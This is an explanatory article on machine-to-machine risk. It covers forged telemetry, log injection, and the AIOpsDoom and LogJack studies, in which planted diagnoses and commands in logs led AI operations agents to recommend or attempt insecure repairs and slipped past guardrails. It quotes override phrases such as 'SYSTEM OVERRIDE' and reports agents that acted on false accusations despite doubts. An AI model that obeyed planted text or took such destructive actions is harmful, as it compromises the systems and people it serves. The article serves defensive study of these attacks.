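# Machine-to-machine risk: how false data can mislead automated agents, APIs and workflows

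## What does it mean to mislead a machine with false data?

Machine-to-machine risk is the danger that an automated system will do harm because another machine gave it a false record. Many automated systems act on records from other machines, often before anyone has looked at them. Cloud platforms add and remove servers according to measured load, and security software locks accounts after repeated failed logins. More recently, companies have deployed programs built on language models that read error reports and repair the faults described.

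Early event messages had human readers. *The BSD syslog Protocol* (Lonvick, 2001) describes a long-used way of sending such messages between computers and compares them to warning flags on ships, which somebody sees, understands and acts on. *CWE-117*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, notes that a tool may now read the messages and pick out important events automatically. Unlike a person, who can phone a colleague about a strange message, a program has only the checks that somebody built into it.

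In machine learning, "synthetic data" usually means artificial examples that developers make to train a model, but synthetic records in the security sense are fabricated accounts of events that never happened, and a working system processes them as real.

### One record, from source to action

A pipeline is a chain of automated steps in which one machine's output is the next machine's input. For example, when a customer mistypes a password at a web shop, the login program adds the time, the username and the result to its log, a file that records events as they happen.

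| Stage | What happens | Who can write there |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The login program composes the line and copies in the username | Whoever controls the program or its machine; in part, anyone who can type into the login form |
| Transport | The network carries the line to a central collector in packets | Machines along the route; other machines that can reach the collector |
| Storage | The collector keeps the line in a file or database | Administrators, the collecting software, and any intruder with write access |
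| Reader | A security program fetches recent lines through an API | Whoever maintains the API or the security program |
| Decision | The program compares the number of failures with a limit in its configuration | Whoever can edit the configuration |
| Action | The program tells the account service to lock the customer out | The security program, through its write access to accounts |

A packet is a small block of data that carries the addresses a network needs to deliver it. An API (application programming interface) is a fixed set of requests that one program can make to another for data or an action. Configuration means the settings that determine how a program behaves, here the number of failures it tolerates. Write access is permission to change a system, not just read from it. Besides logs, systems produce metrics, which are numbers measured at regular intervals, such as processor load,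 and traces, which follow one request through several programs. Logs, metrics and traces together make up a system's telemetry.

Network engineers have long treated the transport stage as hostile. In *Security Considerations Guidelines*, Rescorla and Korver (2003) explain that designers of internet protocols assume the computers at both ends are sound and the attacker has almost complete control of the channel between them. A machine on the route can read, change or remove any packet that passes, and even a machine elsewhere can send packets with a false sender address. Attackers can also falsify stored data. MITRE's *CAPEC-93*, from a companion catalogue of attack patterns, covers people who insert or rewrite log entries where the owner has controlled access badly, to mislead an audit or cover their tracks.

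The customer's ability to influence data at its source is easier to overlook. Someone with no account on the collector and no position on the network can still put any text they choose into the shop's log by typing it as a username. No security control has failed when this happens, because the log is meant to record what people type.

### Forged, altered, replayed and honestly wrong

A forged record is entirely made up. Rescorla and Korver call this message insertion when it happens on a network. An altered record starts out genuine. In their example, the attacker waits for a victim to order goods online, then changes the delivery address but leaves the victim's card number in place. A replayed record is an exact copy of a genuine one, sent again. The attacker doesn't need to be able to read it, since re-sending a captured stock order may be enough to make the trade happen twice. Attackers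 can also mislead a machine by deleting messages, such as alarms.

Data can also be false without an attacker, as when a thermometer drifts out of calibration or a bug reports megabytes as gigabytes. The usual protections do not detect these errors. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines data integrity as the property that data has not been changed without authority or by accident. The definition does not cover whether the information is correct or its source is trustworthy. A thermometer that reads five degrees high can therefore send its values over a perfectly protected link with their integrity intact. Provenance, a record of who or what produced a piece of data and how it was handled, would show which thermometer to inspect, but not that its readings were wrong.

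Shirey also has an entry for deception, in which an authorised party receives false data and believes it. The causes listed there, such as masquerade and falsification, are all things that somebody does. The cause makes no difference to the machine downstream. Here, a false fact is any record that misstates the world, so that a system reasoning correctly from it acts wrongly.

### Two false facts without any AI

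An autoscaler is a program that adds servers when a service is busy and removes them when it is quiet. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, part of the manual for a widely used system that runs software across many machines, gives the rule for one. With "servers" standing in for Kubernetes' "Pods" (running copies of a program), it is:

servers = ceil(current servers × measured load ÷ target load)

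Here "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number. By default the program repeats the calculation every 15 seconds, and it fetches the measured load through an API.

Suppose ten servers are running at 50% load, which is also the target. The autoscaler calculates 10 × 50 ÷ 50 = 10, so nothing changes. If somebody forges a reading of 200%, the calculation becomes 10 × 200 ÷ 50 = 40, so the autoscaler increases the total to 40 servers and the owner pays for 30 that have no work to do. A reading above 100% is plausible because Kubernetes measures load against the capacity that each copy has requested, and a busy copy can use more than it requested. If the forged reading stays at 200% after the new servers start, the next calculation gives 160, and the total keeps quadrupling until it reaches the operator's limit.

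A forged reading of 10% does a different kind of damage, because the calculation becomes 10 × 10 ÷ 50 = 2 servers. Ten servers at 50% load were doing five full servers' worth of work, so the two that remain would each have to run at 250%. Customers see the service slow down or fail while the metric still shows it as nearly idle.

The effect of one forged number depends on where the metric comes from. For processor load, the autoscaler averages over all the copies. If one of the ten reports 200% and the other nine report 50%, the mean is 65% and the autoscaler orders 13 servers, not 40. For a metric that describes something outside the copies, such as the length of a queue, the autoscaler fetches a single value, so it has no other readings to offset a false one. In each of these cases the arithmetic is correct, so a programmer looking for a bug would not find one.

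Log injection introduces a false fact as text rather than as a number. Many programs write whatever a user typed straight into the log, and most logs treat each line as a separate event. If the typed text contains a line break followed by text formatted as a log entry, the log gains a line for an event that never happened. In MITRE's example, a form expects a number, but the attacker enters text that adds a convincing entry for a certain user logging out. In an example from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a guest's failed login also produces an entry for a failed login by the administrator. In the web shop, a handful of these false entries would lock the administrator out. A simple, long-established fix is for the program to reject or encode line breaks before it writes the entry.

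### Planted instructions

The autoscaler uses the measured load only to divide it by the target. If someone sent it a sentence instead of a number, it would report an error. In general, developers of rule-based software decide in advance what it will do with each field, so an outsider can change the values but not the task.

In SQL injection, an old attack, text from a web form reaches a database as part of a command, and the database runs it. David C explains the fix in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Programmers send the command and the data separately, so the database engine never interprets the data as a command. The weakness is serious, but it is a bug that developers know how to remove.

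An agent is a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as a web browser or an email account. In the loop that *RAISED* (2026) describes, the model receives standing instructions from the developer, a list of tools and the user's request. At each turn it either calls a tool or writes a final answer. The program adds the tool's reply to the text the model has already received, and the model works from the longer text at the next turn. Only the tools' replies come from outside the agent's trust boundary, but they sit in the same text as the developer's instructions. David C writes that a language model has no separate notion of data and instructions and only ever predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

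A planted instruction is text that somebody places in data, such as a tool's reply, so that an agent treats it as a command or a recommended fix. It can replace the agent's task, which a load reading cannot do to an autoscaler.

Indirect prompt injection is an attack that plants instructions in material an agent reads while working. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the concept and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could be influenced by text on a web page even when that text was hidden from human visitors. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs, where one candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it. Developers have since trained models to give more weight to trusted instructions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that this training reduces the risk but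 does not remove it, and cites an early benchmark of 1,054 cases in which roughly one attack in four succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4, a model now long superseded.

Agents cannot protect themselves by ignoring every instruction in a tool's reply, because they need to follow some of them to complete their task. *RAISED* mentions a website that prompts visitors to enter a confirmation code from their inbox. An agent that ignored this instruction would fail to do what its user asked.

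### Telling the two apart

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) describes two ways a site selling an airline ticket for £100 could manipulate a shopping agent. In the first, the site tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. In the second, it falsely promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. The agent may buy the same ticket in both cases, but only the command stops it from looking for the best deal. The agent that believes the lie is still looking, and would have chosen well if the refund were real. We can therefore identify a false fact as the problem by asking whether the action would be right if the record were true.

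Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, write a similar difference as a formula. Let I be the agent's instructions, T the data it can trust because a tool generated it (the sender field of an email), U the data that a stranger may have written (the email's body), and A the attacker's text, which always arrives inside U. In slightly simplified notation, a planted instruction succeeds when

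model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

In other words, the model's output is almost the same as if the attacker's text had stood among the instructions. Their own attack succeeds when

model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

Here the agent carries on with the user's task but treats the attacker's text as trusted data. For instance, it might mistake a stranger's comment on a software project for one by the project's maintainer. The agent, its tools and the websites it visits all work as intended, and the attacker only posts a comment or sends an email. The false refund promise can do harm even without being mistaken for trusted data, while it stays in U, where a stranger's words belong.

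The difference matters because most defences address only planted instructions. A guardrail, a separate filter that scans a model's inputs or outputs for attacks, can look for text that reads like a command, but a false refund promise reads the same as a true one. Against the strongest agent defences that Choi and colleagues tested, planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while data disguised as trusted succeeded up to 50% of the time.

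Schlichtkrull tested how readily models pass on plain misinformation. He gave 19 models 60 simulated cases in which a search had returned a misleading document, and asked whether the document belonged in a summary for the user. When the models had no way to check it, they passed the material on in 62% to 98% of cases. This probably reflects their lack of a second source to compare it with more than their reasoning. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and repeating a claim is less serious than acting on it.

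Researchers do not agree on what counts as indirect prompt injection. Choi and colleagues classify both of their attacks this way, whereas *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) limits the term to attacks that depend on embedded instructions and treats misinformation as a separate class. The narrower usage is more helpful because the two problems call for different remedies.

Real attacks can combine false facts with planted instructions. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) tests attacks on agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data sources. In one case, a malicious tool for looking up academic articles falsely reports an error and includes planted instructions as the supposed fix. The agent follows them, opens a file of personal details and changes a phone number.

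Some researchers doubt that separating instructions from data offers much protection. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that an agent must read data to make decisions, so data can steer it without containing a command. The paper proposes that decisions should depend only on content relevant to the task. That would help against flattery or irrelevant pressure, but not against a forged load reading, which is relevant to an autoscaler's task. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) go further in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, arguing that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden action looks legitimate, and that rules tight enough to stop this will also block legitimate work. Their argument leaves open how often such an attack would succeed.

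### The confused deputy

A false fact or a planted instruction does harm through the permissions that the misled program already holds, and gives the attacker no new ones. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because somebody tricks it into using its legitimate powers on their behalf.

The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing records were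 lost. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for which file. His solution was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would use the customer's token for the customer's output and its own token for the statistics.

The autoscaler fits the same description. Whoever forges the load reading has no right to order servers, but the autoscaler does. The problem is harder for agents, because a capability helps only a program that can distinguish between the parties it acts for, and a language model receives input from all of them in one text. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. AIOps agents, which diagnose or repair computer systems,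 often have tools that can change those systems, and they read logs that contain text supplied by outsiders. Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) reports that researchers used false telemetry to lead such agents into harmful repairs, including replacing a software package with an older, vulnerable version.

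## How can an outsider turn an operations agent against its own system?

The harmful downgrade that Schneier on Security reported comes from an experiment in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues. They posted a preprint in August 2025 and published an extended evaluation at USENIX Security, an academic conference, in 2026. The attacker has no account on the target system and cannot edit its logs, but can get text into its error records by sending requests that fail. The operations agent that investigates the errors then recommends a repair that makes the system less secure.

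### How an operations agent handles an incident

Operations agents do work traditionally given to on-call engineers. In CyberWire's podcast interview *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), Pasquini gives the example of an online shop that goes offline. A group of people used to wait for such failures, look for the cause and get the site running again. An operations agent activates when something fails and follows the same steps.

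An alert often starts an operations agent. Monitoring software raises an alert when a measurement, such as the number of failed requests in a minute, crosses a limit. A user's support ticket can also start the agent, and some agents run on a schedule.

During analysis, the agent looks for the root cause, the underlying fault that explains the symptoms. It requests logs, metrics and traces over several rounds, using each result to decide where to look next. It then submits a diagnosis with a proposed repair. Depending on the company's setup, an engineer carries out the repair or another agent does so through a command line.

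An outsider can affect this cycle in two places. They can set off the alert by making enough requests fail, and the logs that the agent reads during its analysis contain text they sent.

### What the attacker needs

Pasquini and colleagues set three conditions for the target. The company must use an operations agent, its application must have a public interface such as a website, and at least one kind of telemetry record must include something visitors send through that interface. They expect the last condition to hold generally wherever a company uses such an agent.

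Koetzle and Pasquini write in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?* that the attacker does not need to know how the target works inside, which agent or language model it uses, which outside inputs end up in the telemetry, or how the records are laid out. The attacker also doesn't know whether a person approves repairs, so the harmful repair has to look ordinary enough to pass with or without human review.

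Earlier research assumed a stronger attacker. Pasquini and colleagues cite two studies of attacks on automated network defences in which the intruder already had privileged access and could alter telemetry directly. However, their own study also assumes a weak defender, a company that has never heard of the attack and does not adapt to it.

### From a failed request to a harmful repair

The paper's example of the attack is an online store. The attacker wants the store's owner to go back to MySQL 5.5, an old version of a common database program with a publicly catalogued security flaw.

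The attacker first scans the site from outside to learn what software it runs. A program called a crawler records the pages and forms that accept input. The attacker then chooses a harmful repair and prepares a short text, attributing the coming errors to a compatibility problem and recommending the older database as the solution. In their preprint, Pasquini and colleagues automated the writing by having GPT-4.1 produce suitable texts from the scan results, the alert the attacker expected to cause and the repair the attacker wanted.

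The attacker then has to get the text into the telemetry. Well-designed applications log errors together with the input that caused them, because engineers need that input for debugging. The team's tool, AIOpsDoom, therefore sends requests that are likely to fail and puts the text in fields it can change without breaking the request altogether. In the paper's example, it requests a product that does not exist and puts the text in the field for the page the visitor came from, where the sender can write anything. The site logs both, so the attacker's recommendation becomes part of a genuine error record. On a test application that imitates a social network, 120 requests produced 29 records containing the attacker's text.

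To activate the agent, the attacker requests a hundred pages that do not exist. Each request causes a 404 ("page not found") error, and the monitoring software raises an alert about the high number of errors. AIOpsDoom can usually do both jobs at once if it sends enough failing requests.

The errors are real, and when the agent looks for their cause, it finds the logs that contain the attacker's text. It reports the compatibility problem as the root cause and proposes the downgrade. Once an engineer or another agent makes the downgrade, the attacker can exploit the old version's flaw.

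The preprint includes an agent's written reasoning from a similar case, in which the false diagnosis was that the web server's support for encryption had caused the problem. Before opening the logs, the agent noted that the metrics showed no clear anomaly and planned to check several services. After reading the web server's log, it treated the cause as established and moved on to submit its answer.

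In a full run with the same false diagnosis, the agent looked up the exact version of the server, which the attacker's text had not mentioned, and added it to the explanation in its report. Pasquini and colleagues found that agents often did this, which made the false diagnosis more convincing to readers.

### A false diagnosis as a shortcut

The team calls its technique adversarial reward-hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines reward hacking as obtaining high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of accomplishing the task. In the interview with CyberWire, Pasquini describes a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dust, so it puts dust back on the floor and collects it again. The robot's designers left that loophole by mistake, but in the adversarial version an attacker creates one on purpose by offering a ready-made answer that lets the agent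 finish without working through the rest of the telemetry.

The text has two parts. The "lead" gives a false but plausible cause for the incident, and the "body" is a planted instruction presented as the recommended fix for that cause. The lead should match the alert, which the attacker can arrange by choosing which errors to cause.

A false diagnosis leaves the agent trying to repair the system, unlike an order to ignore the task. To test how much this mattered, Pasquini and colleagues replaced the false diagnosis with ten stock commands from public sources, such as an order to disregard all previous instructions. They kept the harmful repair and the delivery method the same, chose the setting that had been easiest to attack, and tried each command three times. None of the attempts succeeded. In just over half of the runs, the agent recognised the telemetry as malicious and proposed countermeasures,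 and in most of the others it ignored the text.

These commands are a weak comparison because developers have trained models to resist such well-known phrases. A more original command might have worked better. Still, the result shows that an agent that refuses a crude order can accept the same harmful repair when it comes with a diagnosis.

It is less certain that the agents were looking for a shortcut. Nobody rewarded them during these tests, and they may have treated a relevant sentence in a log as evidence. Agents also stop early when nobody is attacking them. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that a diagnosis agent often failed to examine all the available files and tended to pick the first anomaly it detected. Whatever the cause of this habit, it helps an attacker who can supply a striking anomaly.

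Strict log formatting does not stop the attack. Encoding line breaks prevents classic log injection, but AIOpsDoom's text needs no line break. It stays inside the field where the application put it, such as the name of a user who does not exist. The entry accurately records what somebody typed, and it is correctly formatted, so it passes a format check and the agent still reads the text.

### What the tests found

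Pasquini and colleagues ran their tests on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark that supplies working applications and agents. They attacked a social network, a shop for astronomy equipment and a hotel booking service, each made up of many small programs that communicate over a network. They used two agent designs, ReAct and Flash. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, while Flash adds workflow supervision and can take past failures into account. Both ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and both could read telemetry, run commands and submit a solution.

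The attacker wanted the agent to make one of three repairs: adding a malicious software source, downgrading a service to a vulnerable version, or weakening the configuration, for example by switching health checks to an unencrypted connection. The team tested 36 combinations of application, agent, model and repair, running each one five times on a freshly installed system, for 180 trials. An alert went off when more than 100 requests failed within 60 seconds.

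The agents recommended the attacker's repair in 90% of the trials. The table breaks this down by each part of the set-up.

| Part of the set-up | Option | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Social network | 97% |
| | Astronomy shop | 92% |
| | Hotel booking | 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct | 91% |
| | Flash | 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o | 96% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Harmful repair | Downgrade | 93% |
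| | Malicious software source | 88% |
| | Weaker configuration | 88% |

The attack's success depended most on the application. In the hotel service, outsiders could influence only the traces that recorded the addresses of requested pages. Web addresses cannot contain ordinary spaces, so the encoding garbled the attacker's text, and agents often ignored it. The shop produced a lot of telemetry that outsiders could not influence, so an agent was less likely to open a record containing the attacker's text.

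GPT-4.1 resisted more often than the older GPT-4o, apparently because it more often recognized that a repair recommendation did not belong in an error record. Even so, attacks succeeded 82.2% of the time against Flash with GPT-4.1, the hardest combination to attack. The team suggests that downgrades did best because they resemble normal incident response. That may be true, but each repair had only 60 trials, and the gap between 93% and 88% is three trials.

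The attack did not depend on 404 errors. In the preprint, it succeeded in all ten trials when the team set the alert to respond to failed logins instead, and in 11 of 15 when the agent ran on a schedule with no alert.

A trial counted as a success if the agent recommended a repair that matched the attacker's, so these figures do not measure how often an attacker would go on to break into the system. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether the repairs matched, and the team found no errors in the 20 judgements it checked by hand. The team's breakdown of failures lists 20 unsuccessful runs, although a 90% success rate implies 18. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

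The applications were also working normally before the attack. The correct diagnosis was that somebody was sending bad requests, and there was no real fault that the agent could have found instead of the one the attacker suggested. During a real outage, the agent would find other evidence. The tests don't show whether that evidence would make the false diagnosis less persuasive or just add symptoms that it seems to explain.

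But an attacker can try again. At the hotel service's 82% success rate, two independent attempts would both fail about 3% of the time (0.18 × 0.18). Real attempts would not be fully independent, since a model that recognises the trick once may do so again. A flood of errors also gives the company a chance to notice the attack.

### The detectors missed it

The team repeated the attacks with three existing guardrails: Microsoft's Prompt Shields, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and DataSentinel, an academic detector. Each scanned every line of telemetry and command output for signs of prompt injection. Prompt Shields and Prompt Guard 2 missed all of the attacker's texts, and DataSentinel caught 15%. None raised a false alarm on clean data.

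In the preprint, Pasquini and colleagues give two reasons. The false diagnosis fits the agent's task, and detectors are trained mainly on ordinary prose, which looks different from log entries.

Koetzle and Pasquini say public documentation does not make clear how many commercial operations agents use such guardrails. The team's defence, AIOpsShield, replaces visitors' text with neutral labels before the agent reads it, and it stopped every attack in their tests.

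### Newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are now well behind the best models, and nobody appears to have published a replication of AIOpsDoom on current models. The drop from 96% to 84% between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 suggests that better models may resist more often, but two models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

Related work only partly fills the gap. In *Agent-Native Telemetry*, He and Yu (2026) used two of the same applications to test a new telemetry format that keeps free text separate. None of the 50 injection attempts against each version of the format succeeded, but the tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are no newer than the models already discussed. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted recommended commands in cloud logs and found that eight models ran them verbatim in 0% to 86.2% of trials, depending on the model.

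*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models by giving agents work that was already correct and then wrongly blaming that work for a problem. The study covered 14 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on 365 tasks. In one example, a manager blames a security certificate setting for a fault. The agent finds no replacement certificate and recognises that deleting the setting would disable secure connections to the site, but deletes it anyway and causes an outage.

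The false accusations led to damage in up to 60% of runs, depending on the model. Stronger models often did the damage after finding evidence that the work was sound. The study differs from AIOpsDoom because the accusations named no repair, and because Mao and colleagues deliberately put the facts that would disprove them out of the agent's reach. An operations agent can often check a diagnosis, for example by testing whether the database works. But the study does show that newer models can still act on a false account of what went wrong, even after noticing reasons to doubt it.

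### Would a human approver catch it?

Pasquini and colleagues designed the harmful repairs to look realistic to an engineer, but they did not test them on engineers. They warn that the details an agent adds, such as the exact server version, make a false diagnosis more likely to get past human review. In the CyberWire interview, Pasquini still recommends human confirmation for high-stakes operations. This is consistent with the warning if human review catches some attacks and misses others.

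Some of the paper's diagnoses contain mistakes that a careful engineer could spot. In one, the supposed cause of 404 errors is a server that does not support the current version of an encryption protocol. But a server returns a 404 only after it has received and understood a request, which a failed encrypted connection would normally prevent. An engineer should also notice an unfamiliar software source. A downgrade is harder to question because engineers often go back to an earlier version after a bad update. The approver would need to ask whether there had been a recent update and whether the older version had known security flaws.

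The original log entry has a repair recommendation where a username should be, which is an obvious warning sign. The agent's report presents the same recommendation as the conclusion of an investigation, in fluent prose and with accurate details about the system. If the engineer approving the repair reads only the report, while the site is down and the company is losing sales, they are less likely to catch the problem than if they open the log.

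Checking afterwards whether the repair worked may not help either. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, lists such checks among the safeguards for agents' actions, along with approval and the ability to undo a change. But in this attack, the attacker causes the errors and can stop sending the bad requests soon after the downgrade, so the repair appears to have worked. A useful check would have to cover the security of the new state as well as the error count.

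### Which conditions might fail in a real company?

The attacker's text may never reach the agent. A reader commenting on the Schneier on Security post called the study an interesting laboratory demonstration but doubted that attackers could inject arbitrary telemetry into real systems, because companies generally normalise the data (convert it to a common format) before using it. Normalisation alone is a weak protection, because it does not necessarily remove the text inside a record. A company that masks usernames and browser details for privacy would be better protected.

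Volume is another obstacle for the attacker, since a busy company produces far more telemetry than a test application. Even so, the attacker may need very few records. In the astronomy shop, AIOpsDoom produced only 5.5 records with the attacker's text for every 100 requests, and the attack still succeeded 92% of the time. The alert helps the attacker by directing the agent towards recent errors, many of which the attacker caused.

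The alert might not go off. Public websites constantly receive stray requests for missing pages, so a company may set a high alert threshold or ignore 404 errors. A firewall or a limit on requests from one address could also block the flood of requests before it reaches the application. The trials without an alert suggest that the attack could still succeed, though less often, provided that the agent runs regularly and some of the attacker's text gets through.

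The agent may lack write access. Pasquini told CyberWire that operations agents have administrator-level privileges and can install software or change network routes, but Shah notes that agents in real use may have only read access. A Schneier on Security post mentions both tools that carry out fixes automatically and tools that suggest scripts for an administrator to run. An anonymous commenter on the post described an agent at a large company that caused an outage by sending wrong route updates to network equipment. That account is unverified and involves no attacker, but it illustrates the kind of access the attack requires. If the agent is read-only, the attacker needs a person to make the change.

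Finally, the repair has to give the attacker a way in. In the MySQL example, the company may keep its database on a private network where only the application can connect to it, so an outsider would need another way to reach the flaw. The malicious software source avoids this problem because installing a program from it would run the attacker's code inside the system.

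## How often do agents obey commands planted in logs?

Pasquini and colleagues tested whether agents would recommend a harmful repair. In April 2026, Shah used LogJack to test whether agents would try to run a planted command themselves. Later that year, the security startup Tenet Security demonstrated similar attacks on coding agents connected to Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare, which many companies use to run or monitor their websites.

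### What LogJack tested

Shah, who works at Amazon but did the study independently, stored 42 records in real Amazon cloud services. Thirty-two contained an attack, and the other ten were harmless, for comparison.

| Kind of record | What it holds | Attacks | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudWatch logs | Messages from running applications | 13 | 4 |
| SSM error reports | Incident reports, kept in a store for settings and short texts | 6 | 2 |
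| Build output | Messages from the tools that build and test new code | 6 | 2 |
| CloudTrail events | A history of actions in the cloud account | 3 | 0 |
| Lambda logs | Messages from small programs that run on demand | 4 | 2 |

The crudest attacks contain a phrase such as "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". Others imitate the notes engineers write for each other. One contains an error message about an application lacking permission for an operation, a reference to a made-up, numbered company procedure, and a recommendation to give the application much wider permissions. Shah also obscured some commands by splitting them across lines or placing them inside structured data.

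Depending on the attack, the planted command would expand an account's permissions, copy data out, change settings or create new cloud resources. Six of the attacks are meant to achieve remote code execution, where the attacker gets a machine to run a program of their choice.

In LogJack, the agent had three tools for reading records and two for running commands. Shah's test program intercepted every command before it took effect, so commands reported as "run" were only attempted. Each trial lasted up to eight turns, but the program ended it early if the agent issued a command that matched any of a list of dangerous patterns, such as changing permissions or running a downloaded script.

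Shah tested eight models, each with three versions of the agent's instructions. The "active" version told the agent that it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The "passive" version added that it should report its findings and not carry out any fixes. The "encouraged" version told it to carry out any fix it identified. Each model faced each of the 32 attacks five times with each version, for 160 trials per model per version.

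### Obedience and influence

The hijack rate is the share of trials in which the agent's first dangerous command was the planted one, word for word. The influence rate is the share in which the agent issued any dangerous command. If a log recommends giving an application one set of permissions and the agent gives it a different set, the trial counts only towards the influence rate. The table gives both rates under the active instructions. It also shows how often each model issued a dangerous command after reading harmless records, and how often it recognised an attack.

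| Model | Hijack rate | Influence rate | Dangerous command on harmless records | Recognised the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 80% |
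| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% | 72% |

A model with a low hijack rate can still issue many dangerous commands. Devstral ran the planted command in fewer than one in six trials but issued a dangerous command in more than half of the trials. It rarely did so with harmless records, so the planted text probably caused most of the dangerous commands, including those the model wrote itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 31 of the 160 trials that contained one. It issued none in its 50 trials with harmless records.

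Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, issued dangerous commands slightly more often with harmless records than with attacks, so its influence rate is no evidence that the attacks made it more dangerous overall. Its hijack rate of 8.8% is better evidence of the attacks' effect, because the planted commands appeared only in the attack records.

Llama acted dangerously in 22 of its 50 trials with harmless records. Some of these records describe incidents that engineers have already resolved, including the steps they took. A model that runs whatever it reads will repeat those steps. Shah points out that such an agent is dangerous even without an attacker.

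Each trial ended at the first dangerous command, so the hijack rate may be too low. An agent that ran a dangerous command of its own might have run the planted one next. Sonnet's 0% therefore means only that the planted command was never the first dangerous command it ran. In the 31 trials that ended on another dangerous command, we don't know whether the model would have gone on to run the planted one. Shah also calls the influence rate a lower bound because trials ended early, but that rate counts trials with any dangerous command, so stopping at the first one can't change it.

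Whether an attack worked depended heavily on its wording. GPT-4o did not follow a "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" message in any of five trials, but followed one containing a made-up procedure in all five. Devstral ran a planted permission change every time, with the explanation that "the resolution is documented in the logs".

Six of the eight models tried to run the attacker's program in at least some remote code execution trials. Llama and Gemini did so in 29 of 30 trials, GPT-4o in 22 and Kimi in five. Neither Claude model did so under any instructions.

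### Telling the agent not to act

The passive instructions stopped nearly all of the attacks. Four models never ran the planted command, Opus and Qwen ran it in 0.6% of trials, and Gemini ran it in 1.9%, but Llama still ran it in 30%. When the records were harmless, no model issued a dangerous command.

This protection takes one sentence to add, but it rules out automatic repair. The agent can also still pass the planted command to a person. LogJack counted only the commands that agents issued, so an agent could obey its passive instructions, recommend the attacker's fix in its report and still get a perfect score.

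Encouraging the agent to act had a less consistent effect. In the remote code execution trials, GPT-4o's count rose from 22 to 28 and Devstral's from 15 to 19, but Llama's fell from 29 to 19. Shah does not explain the fall.

### Recognising an attack and acting anyway

The two Claude models recognised by far the most attacks and had the lowest hijack rates. But Shah argues that recognising an attack and resisting it are separate abilities, because Sonnet recognised the attack in 115 trials and still issued dangerous commands in 31.

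Those totals do not prove the point, because all the dangerous commands could have come from trials in which the model failed to recognise the attack. Sonnet missed the attack in 45 trials and produced 31 dangerous commands, while Opus missed it in 32 trials and acted dangerously in 25. To settle the matter, Shah would need to report how many trials contained both recognition of the attack and a dangerous command.

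A single Gemini case is better evidence. The model identified a planted command as suspicious and removed the most obviously malicious part, a web address for sending data to the attacker. It then ran the rest of the command, which changed a setting on a live system. Shah calls this "sanitize and execute". The model seems to have treated the web address as the whole problem and the remaining command as a legitimate repair.

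### Why guardrails missed the planted commands

Shah also passed the records through four guardrails. The guardrails logged what they detected but did not block anything, so they had no effect on the agents' behaviour.

| Guardrail | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield | 1 of 32 |
| Google's Model Armor | 0 of 32 |
| ProtectAI's open-source classifier | 1 of 32, plus one false alarm on a harmless record |
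| Amazon's Bedrock guardrail | No score, because it does not inspect tool results |

Azure's tool caught only one attack, a "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" message. Amazon's result reflects a gap in coverage rather than a failed test. Its guardrail does not check tool results, and agents receive logs as tool results, so a company that relied on it would have no check on the logs its agents read.

The guardrails detected the same planted commands when Shah presented them without the surrounding log format. The timestamps, service names and error codes had apparently made the text look like ordinary operational data. Pasquini and colleagues had suggested much the same explanation for AIOpsDoom, and Shah's comparison supports it more directly.

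Checking the commands that an agent issues worked somewhat better, since dangerous commands contain recognisable patterns, but Shah gives no detection rates for this.

### How far LogJack's figures apply

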